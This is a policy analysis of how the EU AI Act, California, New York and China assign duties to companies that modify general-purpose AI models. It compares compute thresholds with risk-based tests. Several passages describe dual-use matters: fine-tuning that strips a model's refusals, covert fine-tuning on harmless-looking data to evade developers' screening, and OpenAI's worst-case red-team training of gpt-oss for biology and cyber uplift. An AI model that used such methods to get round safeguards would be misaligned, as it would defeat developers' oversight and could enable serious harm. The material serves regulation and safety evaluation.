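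Some open models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative. To qualify, the modifier must release the weights and information about the model's structure and use, license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it, and not charge for the model. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk.

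The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. When a modifier becomes the provider of a changed version, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. The modifier must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security breaches. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines do not limit these safety duties to the modification. Such a limit seems unworkable, because testing a modified model for dangerous abilities necessarily also tests what the original contributed.

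Under the same assumptions, reaching the fallback threshold for such a model would take at least about 1.9 million hours on a single H100 chip, so the companies affected are likely to be large developers.

### Six ways to become a provider

The check covers duties for AI systems as well as models. Hacker and Holweg identify six ways in which a company using someone else's AI can become a provider. Four concern systems and are based on the Act's text. The other two concern models, and they reach these by analogy with rules written for high-risk systems.

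| What the company does | What it becomes | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a general-purpose model into an AI system | Provider of the system | Text of Article 3(68) |
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | Provider of the high-risk system | Text of Article 25(1)(a) |
| Puts its name or trademark on a general-purpose model | Provider of the model | Analogy with Article 25(1)(a) |
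| Changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one | Provider of the high-risk system | Text of Article 25(1)(c) |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Provider of the high-risk system | Text of Article 25(1)(b) |
| Substantially modifies a general-purpose model | Provider of the model | Analogy with Article 25(1), supported by Recital 109 |

Building a model into a system is the most common of these and often adds few legal duties. If the system is not high-risk, the company mainly has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to an AI. It does not take on the duties for the model.

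The argument about branding a model is more open to dispute. Hacker and Holweg imagine a firm that offers its staff an assistant based on GPT-4 under the name "PromptCompany-GPT". They argue that using the firm's name suggests it helped develop the model and leads people to extend their trust in the firm to the model, just as branding a high-risk system would. The firm could avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated name such as "UnicornGPT". However, the Act defines a model provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A firm that renames a finished model has done only part of this, and the Commission's published examples of model providers do not include such a firm.

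A user can become a provider by changing an AI system's purpose, without doing any technical work. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a human resources department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few job candidates. In their view, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results.

Draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026 complicates this example. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission would look at how the original provider describes its system. If the provider presents the system as suitable for a broad range of uses and does not exclude high-risk ones, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses. On that view, the original provider may already be responsible for a high-risk system, and the human resources department may not have changed the system's purpose.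 If the provider's terms do exclude recruitment, the department's use would change that purpose, and Hacker and Holweg's conclusion would follow.

For a high-risk system, Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original conformity assessment did not plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check a provider carries out before putting such a system on the market. The definition does not mention compute, so fine-tuning a recruitment system for three hours could make a company the provider of a high-risk system, even though the compute used is far below the threshold for the underlying model.

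The Act's model and high-risk rules would probably not specifically require either the car insurer or the base developer to test whether the finished chatbot discriminates. Hacker and Holweg classify car insurance as outside the Act's high-risk uses, unlike life and health insurance. If the insurer builds the chatbot by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own records, it becomes a system provider with transparency duties, but probably not a model provider under the one-third rule. The base developer's duties cover the original model. Discrimination law would still apply, and a health insurer doing the same would have to meet the high-risk requirements once they take effect.

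### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

Several figures in Hacker and Holweg's article are out of date because it discusses a draft that the European Commission (2025) consulted on in April and May of that year. The one-third threshold for modifiers stayed the same, but other parts changed.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above which a model is presumed to be general-purpose | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
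| Modifier uses more than a third of the original compute | Becomes a provider | Likely becomes a provider |
| Original and modification together first exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | Modifier becomes a provider of a model with systemic risk | No separate rule for modifiers |
| Base developer uses more than a third to update its own model | Creates a new model | Remains the same model |

The Commission raised the general-purpose threshold after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples were academic and non-profit research projects that did not represent the models the Act should cover.

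Dropping the combined-compute rule may have opened a gap. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, so the modifier would have become a provider under the draft. Under the final guidelines, the modifier does not meet the indicative criterion because the added compute is less than a third of the original. The Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk is significant. Hacker and Holweg had praised the draft rule because it prevented companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them.

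The final guidelines also treat base developers and modifiers differently. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a base developer's later work on its model never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. Another company doing the same work would become a new provider. The base developer must keep its documentation and any systemic-risk assessment up to date, but it does not have to redo them from scratch.

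### What changed in 2026

The Commission gained powers to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover modifiers, appear to be unchanged. In May 2026, the Commission's web page for them listed no revised edition. Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but the 10²³ threshold it describes comes from the July 2025 text.

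The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act and has applied since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as recruitment and education now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 therefore has more time to prepare.

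Mayer Brown explains that the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service before those dates only if the systems undergo significant design changes afterwards. A company could therefore bring an older system under the rules by modifying it. It is unclear whether the later dates also apply to public authorities that operate such systems.

Guidance on the most relevant questions was still missing in mid-2026. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The think tank CERRE reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) that the Commission's AI Office was still developing both. Until they appear, a modifier of a high-risk system has the definition in Article 3(23) but no official examples of what counts as a substantial modification.

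### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies only to much larger models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Successive rounds of training therefore add up, which they do not under the most literal reading of the EU guidelines.

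A modifier does not necessarily become responsible when the total crosses that threshold. SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations modifying another developer's model that took 8 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but the modifier supplied only a third of it. It would probably not be a frontier developer, although this is arguable because of the rule that includes the original training run. In the EU, the same company would probably be a provider with systemic-risk duties, because it used half as much compute as the original developer.

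The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

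SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That was 30% of the original compute for a model at the minimum size, close to the Commission's one third, but only 10% for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill classed a model modified below the threshold as a "derivative" of the covered model and required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Some company would always have been responsible for a modified version, but base developers would have had to answer for changes they had not made. The EU guidelines avoid that burden but can leave a small modification without a provider of its own.

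### China

China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI internally without offering it to the public in mainland China.

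China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, distinguishes filing from a simpler registration. Registration is for applications that directly call an already filed model, through an API or otherwise. The operator registers with a local office of the regulator and tells users which model the application relies on.

This route depends on whether the application calls the filed model directly, and the regulator mentions no compute threshold in describing it. A firm that adds an interface and a system prompt to a filed model seems to qualify, but one that fine-tunes the model and runs its own version fits the description less easily and may need a separate filing. If so, a modification far too small to make the modifier a model provider in the EU could require a full security assessment in China before the service opens to the public.

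## Judging a modification by its risk as well as its compute

The European Commission's one-third rule is clear and easy for a modifier to apply, but compute is a poor measure of danger. A few hours of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, and a new system prompt or document store can make a product more dangerous without any training. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold and add a structured review of whom a change could harm. Other researchers would regulate modifiers that have reason to suspect a change is dangerous, or would measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

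### The case for a compute threshold

The main advantage of a threshold is legal certainty. A company can work out before training whether it will take on new duties, and a regulator can check this against hardware records. A review of possible harms is less predictable because two competent reviewers may disagree.

A high threshold also exempts most modifiers. Williams and colleagues expect regulation to burden small firms most. Some would leave the market or never enter it, which would strengthen the largest developers. Others might ignore rules they could not afford to follow if they thought enforcement unlikely. Safety work could also get worse. If thousands of modifiers had to argue in detail that their models were safe, there might be too few experts to write the arguments, and regulators might not have time to read them.

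An economic principle also supports leaving the burden with base developers. Under the least-cost avoider principle, the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use it to argue for regulating base models that only write code, since one developer acting at the source can save a thousand companies from acting separately. They also concede that the AI Act gives the threshold some support. Legislators applied Article 25 only to high-risk systems, which suggests they wanted the model duties to fall mainly on the original providers.

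A defender of the threshold can also accept that it misses some dangerous changes and leave those to liability rules, discrimination law and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Williams and colleagues point out that a company could stop training just below the threshold, or restructure the training to use less compute. A more serious problem is that many risky changes involve no training. CERRE describes a retailer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. Its human resources department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor supplies. This may change the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same.

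### Combining compute with consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg compare three ways of deciding whether a modification is substantial enough to make the modifier a provider. The strictest treats every fine-tune as potentially substantial until thorough tests show that the model's risks are materially unchanged. This fits the evidence that small changes can have large effects, including emergent misalignment, but many modifiers lack the expertise or resources for such tests. The most lenient sets a compute threshold and treats fine-tunes below it as insubstantial, even though some will be dangerous. The Commission's guidelines come close to this approach.

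Their own proposal is the compute and consequence scanning test, or CCS test, which works as follows:

1. The modifier compares its training compute with the compute used for the original model. If it used more than a third as much, it becomes a provider.
2. If it used less, or if the change involved no training, it carries out a consequence scan, a structured review of whom the change could harm and how.
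3. If the scan finds a major risk resulting from the modification, the modifier becomes a provider despite the low compute.

A modifier caught by either part of the test could still avoid provider status by producing extensive evidence that the change was not substantial. Hacker and Holweg accept a compute threshold as high as one third only because the scan always accompanies it.

A developer whose modification significantly changed any risk relevant under the AI Act would take on the general duties of model providers, such as documentation. The heavier safety duties would apply only if the change concerned systemic risk.

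Hacker and Holweg apply the test to a range of modifications. Their main conclusions are:

| Modification | Provider of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from an ordinary company archive | No | No significant new risk |
| Retrieval from outdated maintenance manuals | No | The fault lies in the documents, and liability law covers the harm |
| Retrieval from a nuclear oversight agency's files | Yes, if the scan finds a major risk | The files could contribute to a catastrophe |
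| System prompt that tells the model to produce hate speech | Possibly | The instruction itself creates a major risk |
| Light fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Generally no | Few new risks expected |
| Light fine-tuning on skewed customer data for car insurance | Yes | The model may discriminate |
| Fine-tuning on news reports about named people | Yes | The model may make false accusations |
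| Training on human feedback | Yes, unless tests show that risks are stable | It can change how the model makes decisions |
| Changing the weights to remove safeguards | Yes | Dangerous behaviour becomes more likely |

The test would change the answer for the car insurer in the earlier example. Its fine-tuning is tens of thousands of times too small to meet the one-third rule, but a scan of its historical records should reveal the risk of discrimination. The test would also cover someone who uses a small amount of training to remove a powerful model's safeguards, a case that the Commission's documents leave unclear.

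The maintenance case is harder to reconcile with the test. A scan would show that wrong instructions for heavy machinery could kill a worker, which sounds like a major risk. Yet Hacker and Holweg conclude that the company should not become a model provider. They reason that the safety tests required of model providers would often compare the assistant's answers with the company's own documents, and so would not reveal that the documents were out of date. Liability law already gives the company a reason to keep its documents current. For retrieval, they would therefore reserve provider status for catastrophic risks, such as those involving nuclear or biological weapons. In effect, this adds a condition to the test: besides the risk being major, a model provider's duties must be a useful way to reduce it.

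A modifier that trains a model on human feedback, by contrast, counts as a provider unless it can show that the model's risks have remained stable, much as under the strictest of the three approaches. But developers often use human feedback to make models safer. A hospital that used it to make a model more cautious would have to prove that it had not made a substantial modification, while a firm that fine-tuned a model on industrial records would usually need only a scan.

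The scan is also least reliable when the training data looks harmless. A reviewer can see that old insurance decisions might contain bias, but would probably find nothing wrong with Alpaca or Dolly, the collections of everyday instructions that weakened refusals in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that measuring a change in risk takes statistical testing, and the scan is an easier substitute. A few standard safety tests before and after fine-tuning would catch some of the changes that a scan on paper would miss.

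### Scoring possible failures

Hacker and Holweg take consequence scanning from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method for finding how a product or process could fail and deciding which failures to address first. They do not prescribe a form for the scan. A modifier using FMEA would list the possible failures, work out whom each could harm and what might cause it, and then score them.

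In the traditional version of FMEA, a team gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the harm would be, and occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen. Detectability measures how hard it would be to notice the failure before it caused harm, so a high score is bad. The team multiplies the three:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability.

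The result ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team deals with the highest numbers first and then scores those failures again.

Suppose a company trains an advice chatbot on human feedback to make it sound warmer. The failure under review is harmful advice to someone in a mental health crisis. The scores in this example are invented, but Hacker and Holweg discuss a similar case in which the people preparing the training left out psychological warning signs.

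| Factor | Before | After | Assumed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 9 | The advice could contribute to a user's death |
| Occurrence | 2 | 5 | The feedback rewarded agreement and omitted warning signs |
| Detectability | 3 | 7 | Bad advice now appears late in long conversations, which the company's tests do not cover |
| Product | 54 | 315 | |

The scores help the company decide what to do. The company can add examples of people in crisis to the training data and test longer conversations, but it cannot make the harm less severe.

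The product can mislead because the scores are ranks, which put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. If an occurrence score of 2 means one conversation in 100,000 and a score of 5 means one in 1,000, a failure that moves from 2 to 5 becomes 100 times more frequent while its score becomes only 2.5 times higher. The rise from 54 to 315 therefore does not mean that the chatbot is about six times as dangerous.

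Multiplying ranks can also put failures in the wrong order. A rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team that worked strictly from the highest score down would deal with the nuisance first. One remedy is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score.

Small differences in judgement can also change the outcome. If the company had scored occurrence as 4 and detectability as 5 after the training, the product would have been 180, and a rule of acting only on scores above 200 would have left the problem unaddressed. A regulator that used the product as a legal threshold would give modifiers a reason to choose the lower scores.

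### A middle tier of duties

Under the current rules, a modifier either counts as a provider, with all the corresponding duties, or has no duties for the model. In borderline cases, a modest change in the assessed risk could therefore bring the full set of duties. Hacker and Holweg propose replacing this all-or-nothing rule with two tracks and using the CCS test to sort modifications between them.

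A company that made a substantial modification would have to evaluate the modification's risks before release, in proportion to the size of the change. The evaluation would cover effects on public safety, fundamental rights and the stability of wider systems. For a minor modification, the company would only have to analyse the consequences internally and record the analysis, without testing the model before release. People who were harmed would rely on liability law, which Hacker and Holweg want legislators to strengthen.

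On the first track, the company judges whether a change is risky through a quick screening and then evaluates it with a proper test, so the process isn't circular. The car insurer would screen its change by noticing that old decisions might contain bias. It would then evaluate the change by running applications through the chatbot and measuring how it treats different groups. On the second track, no test follows the screening, so a dangerous change that the screening missed would be released.

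Other industries already sort modifications into tiers. Williams and colleagues describe how drug makers in the EU and the UK can make minor changes to a licensed medicine by notifying the regulator, but need approval for changes that could affect its safety, quality or efficacy. Aviation authorities also treat minor and major changes to aircraft differently. These systems use a product that a regulator has already approved as the baseline for judging a change, but most base models have no equivalent approval.

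### Limiting duties to modifiers with reason for concern

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more hesitant than Hacker and Holweg about regulating modifiers. They would first issue voluntary guidance, regulate base developers and monitor whether modified models cause harm. If these steps proved insufficient, they would want criteria that track risk well, are easy to measure, are hard to game and do not cover too many companies. They assess 15 candidate criteria, and none meets all four aims.

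| Criterion | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Compute used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses small, dangerous changes |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | More informative than the type of change alone | Misses small datasets and changes without fine-tuning |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Can single out dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
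| Improvement in capability | Tracks some risks well | Requires tests after the change |
| Whether the original safety case still holds | Tracks some risks well | Requires tests after the change |

Williams and colleagues define a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A base developer might argue that its model is safe because it refuses requests for help with weapons and lacks the skill to plan an attack unaided. If a modifier fine-tunes the model on legal contracts and shows that both claims still hold, it can rely on the original safety case. If the refusals have weakened, the modifier needs new safeguards or a new argument.

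Because this criterion is based on the reasons for considering the original model safe, it would catch a small change that undermined one of them. It also lets the modifier build on earlier work instead of starting again. But it works only if the base developer has written a safety case and shared enough of it for others to check. It would also be of little help to the car insurer if the original safety case covered weapons and cyberattacks but not discrimination.

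Williams and colleagues combine several criteria in sequence for a possible future law. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated. It would then have duties if it had intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had other reason to believe that its modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the base developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

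Their example of heavy compute use is 10% of the amount at which a base model becomes regulated. If a law covered base models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure would be 10²⁴ for every modifier. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the threshold for modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, or 33 times as high.

The sequence covers someone who deliberately removes safeguards, but it can miss a company that unknowingly weakens a model's refusals by training on harmless data and has no other reason for concern. The CCS test would at least require that company to run a scan. However, the sequence would exempt far more companies than the CCS test would. The car insurer, for example, would have no duties if it had started from a small, unregulated model.

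### Measuring the change in behaviour

The decision could also depend on how the modification changes the model's behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to assess this change. One is to test the original and modified models directly. The other is to predict the difference in behaviour using proxies, such as the type of fine-tuning and the amount of compute and data.

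Direct tests can compare the models' overall capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and the two comparisons may give different results. If two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, their scores are identical, but they may fail on entirely different questions. Comparing individual answers would then reveal that 40 had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

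Proxies are faster and cheaper, but someone first has to show that they predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to test this. In principle, the results could show whether one third of the original compute is a sensible threshold, or whether the type of data matters more.

The study does not set a threshold for either approach, which it describes as a policy and legal decision. The size of a behavioural change does not show whether the change is harmful. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests far more often could alter its behaviour as much as training it to accept them. Behavioural measurements would therefore work better as evidence within a risk assessment than as a replacement for one.

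Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique that can guarantee limits on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. This makes it hard for a base developer to promise that its safety case will still hold after fine-tuning on, say, 10,000 examples.

According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the collection that includes this study informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The Commission nevertheless chose compute as its main indicator.

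### Who decides, and on what legal basis

The CCS test relies on modifiers to assess themselves, although a company that finds a major risk takes on new duties. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers. A company following that advice would have a reason to find only minor risks. It might also make honest mistakes, particularly if it could access the model only through an API. A written scan would give a court or regulator something to examine, but only after an accident.

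Williams and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their own proposal, which relies on modifiers to judge whether a risk might be unacceptable. They consider this flexibility necessary because modifications vary widely and the techniques change quickly. The authority would at least learn through registration which companies had made risky changes, but only if those companies had recognised the risk.

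Even an honest assessment can miss risks that arise between products. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor retrains its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, the second system's alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed it, because the scores it receives now mean something different. A scan of the first product alone could correctly report an improvement and miss this problem.

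The term "major risk" is also too vague. Hacker and Holweg give examples but no scale or cut-off, and in their maintenance case a possible death is not always enough to make a risk major. This vagueness could affect many companies. CERRE, whose series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, warns that setting the bar too low for general-purpose systems could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Regulators could make the CCS test more predictable by publishing worked examples and listing risks that always count as major.

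The legal basis is also uncertain. Hacker and Holweg argue by analogy with Article 25, borrowing the Act's definition of a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that this definition does not translate directly to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose. A company facing a fine could also argue that legislators could have extended Article 25 to models but did not.

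The Commission could use part of the CCS test, without the analogy, in the case-by-case assessment its guidelines provide for. Under the guidelines, removing a powerful model's safeguards might count as a significant change, but discrimination by a car insurance chatbot probably would not.

Even if a court accepted the analogy, the insurer's new duties would mainly concern documentation and copyright. Only the proposed middle tier would specifically require the insurer to evaluate the chatbot's effects on fundamental rights. Hacker and Holweg would prefer the Commission to introduce that tier through a delegated act, a form of binding secondary legislation.

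## Testing a base model before others modify it

The developer of a base model cannot test every version others will make, but it can build some of the most dangerous versions itself and test them before release, as OpenAI did in 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss models. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can also limit fine-tuning, vet customers and monitor their use. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely mainly on the tests it runs and the safety margins it sets before release.

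### Measures a base developer can take

Williams and colleagues expect that lawmakers will need to make base developers deal with the risks of later modifications. They list six kinds of duty in addition to sharing information with modifiers.

| Measure | What the base developer does | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for risky modifications | Makes modified versions and checks whether they are more dangerous | Still possible, but a bad result comes too late to withdraw the model |
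| Safety margin ("buffer") | Keeps the original far enough below the danger level to allow for later changes | Works only if the developer set it before release |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Caps the amount of training or blocks certain subjects | Only as a licence term |
| Customer vetting | Refuses customers with a record of harmful modifications | Reaches people who download from the developer, but not those who get a copy elsewhere |
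| Monitoring | Looks for prohibited data or weakened safeguards and cuts off access | Covers only what modifiers make public, with no access to cut off |
| Stated safe parameters | Lists prohibited changes and the point at which the margin runs out | Still possible, but hard to enforce |

A buffer leaves room for modifications that make a model more dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous once it scores 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its own trials show that fine-tuning can raise the score by up to 15 points. It would then release the model only if the original scored below 45%. This buffer is adequate only if the trials accurately predict how much modifiers can raise the score. If a modifier finds better training data and gains 20 points, the buffer is too small.

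Modifiers can see from the safe parameters how far those trials went. A developer might state that it tested fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples and that anyone who uses more should test the model again. This describes what the developer tested and is not a guarantee about any particular dataset.

Williams and colleagues give the example of capping fine-tuning at 10% of the original training compute, with extra checks for customers who need more. Under that cap, a customer could train the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation on about 1.5 trillion tokens, 15,000 times the 100 million that the company used. The cap would keep customers below the EU's one-third threshold, but it would not prevent a small, dangerous change. A ban on fine-tuning for certain subjects, such as weapons, would target dangerous changes more directly but would be harder to enforce.

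To vet customers effectively, developers would also need access to a central register of breaches that shows whether a customer has misused another company's model. Without it, a customer banned by one developer could go to another.

By March 2025, many developers already claimed to do some of this voluntarily. Williams and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's policy of including buffers in its capability assessments and Anthropic's tests of models with added agent software. They also cite terms of use that forbid customers to bypass safety features. A legal duty would extend these practices to developers that have not adopted them.

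Good testing by the base developer could also reduce the work required of modifiers. In their sketch of a future law, Williams and colleagues suggest a possible exemption for those who alter a model's safeguards, if the base developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed. The base developer would have to test the worst case to show this.

### Screening on fine-tuning services

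A base developer that sells fine-tuning through an API can check the customer's data before training and the new model afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer could look for data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, check whether the training has weakened the model's safeguards, and revoke access if it finds either. They also cite OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation, which in March 2025 set rate limits on how much a customer could do in a given time, regardless of what the data contained.

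Checking the data will catch a customer who uploads openly dangerous material, but it would probably miss harmless-looking datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Someone can also try to evade the check with covert fine-tuning, which uses data that looks harmless to teach harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues list this as one way to get around a closed developer's controls.

Testing the finished model is better at catching accidental damage. The developer already has the tests and both sets of weights, so it can put the same unsafe requests to the original and new versions and compare the answers. A covertly trained model might still pass if its harmful behaviour appears only in situations the tests don't cover. If the developer later discovered the misuse, it could cut off the customer.

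These checks also reduce privacy. To screen the car insurer's training data, the base developer would have to examine records about the insurer's customers. Monitoring the chatbot in use could mean storing conversations for long periods, which Williams and colleagues warn could encourage widespread surveillance.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover a reasonable range of the changes malicious parties could feasibly make to it, since they could make it more harmful. The makers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are of little use for predicting how a copy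 will behave after someone has retrained it to comply.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could collect specialised data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then played this attacker, using OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods on a near-final copy of the larger model.

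The researchers made one version of the model that complied with nearly all unsafe requests and two more trained to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in cybersecurity. They trained the biology version on specialist material and to use a web browser better. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 challenges, mostly from hacking competitions, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. They did not test for self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from a worrying level.

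OpenAI tested whether a modified gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, its term for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. To see whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open models, they also ran the biology tests on DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

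| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the worst-case training | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others | No better on any test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
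| Compared with human experts | Better at written questions about biological threats, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not measured |

A developer that tests only the released version of a model could mistake a refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. On one biology test, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after the worst-case training it exceeded the expert score.

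The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so refusals did not affect those results. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble using tools. More training on hacking challenges did little to fix these weaknesses. In simulated computer networks, every model failed unless the researchers gave it hints.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the biological risks of new technology, worked with OpenAI on further tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the evidence and, according to OpenAI, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

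The evidence that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models is fairly good. Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same worst-case training, so the tests probably exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. But small additions can accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 3 points better than the last, the best open model ends up 30 points better, even though no single release looked alarming. The researchers warn of this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

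The evidence is weaker on gpt-oss's absolute level of capability. The training data was limited, the software tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. o3, the model used for comparison, may also have been close to the High threshold. OpenAI had judged it to be below High, but in July 2025 the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Published weights also remain available while training methods improve, so a future attacker may be able to make gpt-oss more capable at dangerous tasks than OpenAI could in 2025.

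The test also depended heavily on OpenAI, the company that wanted to release the model. OpenAI chose what kind of attacker to imagine, trained the modified versions and judged the results. It did not release those versions, so outsiders cannot rerun its tests on them. They can repeat the whole exercise on the public weights, but they would need a large budget and would lack OpenAI's in-house training software. A small base developer would face the same obstacles in testing its own model.

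The results have limited use for most modifiers. They concern deliberate attempts to create a biological or cyber threat, so the car insurer could not use them to learn whether training a chatbot on the company's records might make it discriminate.

### Whether safeguards survive further training

Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly 0% while keeping its scores on benchmarks such as graduate-level science questions. People had already published "uncensored" versions of several other open models. An open-weight developer should therefore assume that a determined modifier can remove the model's trained refusals without ruining it.

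Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biological information, and roughly halved the material it used from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that the two performed about equally well on biology.

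Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect, although the two models may have differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also list as a limitation that putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which they did not try, might make the model more dangerous.

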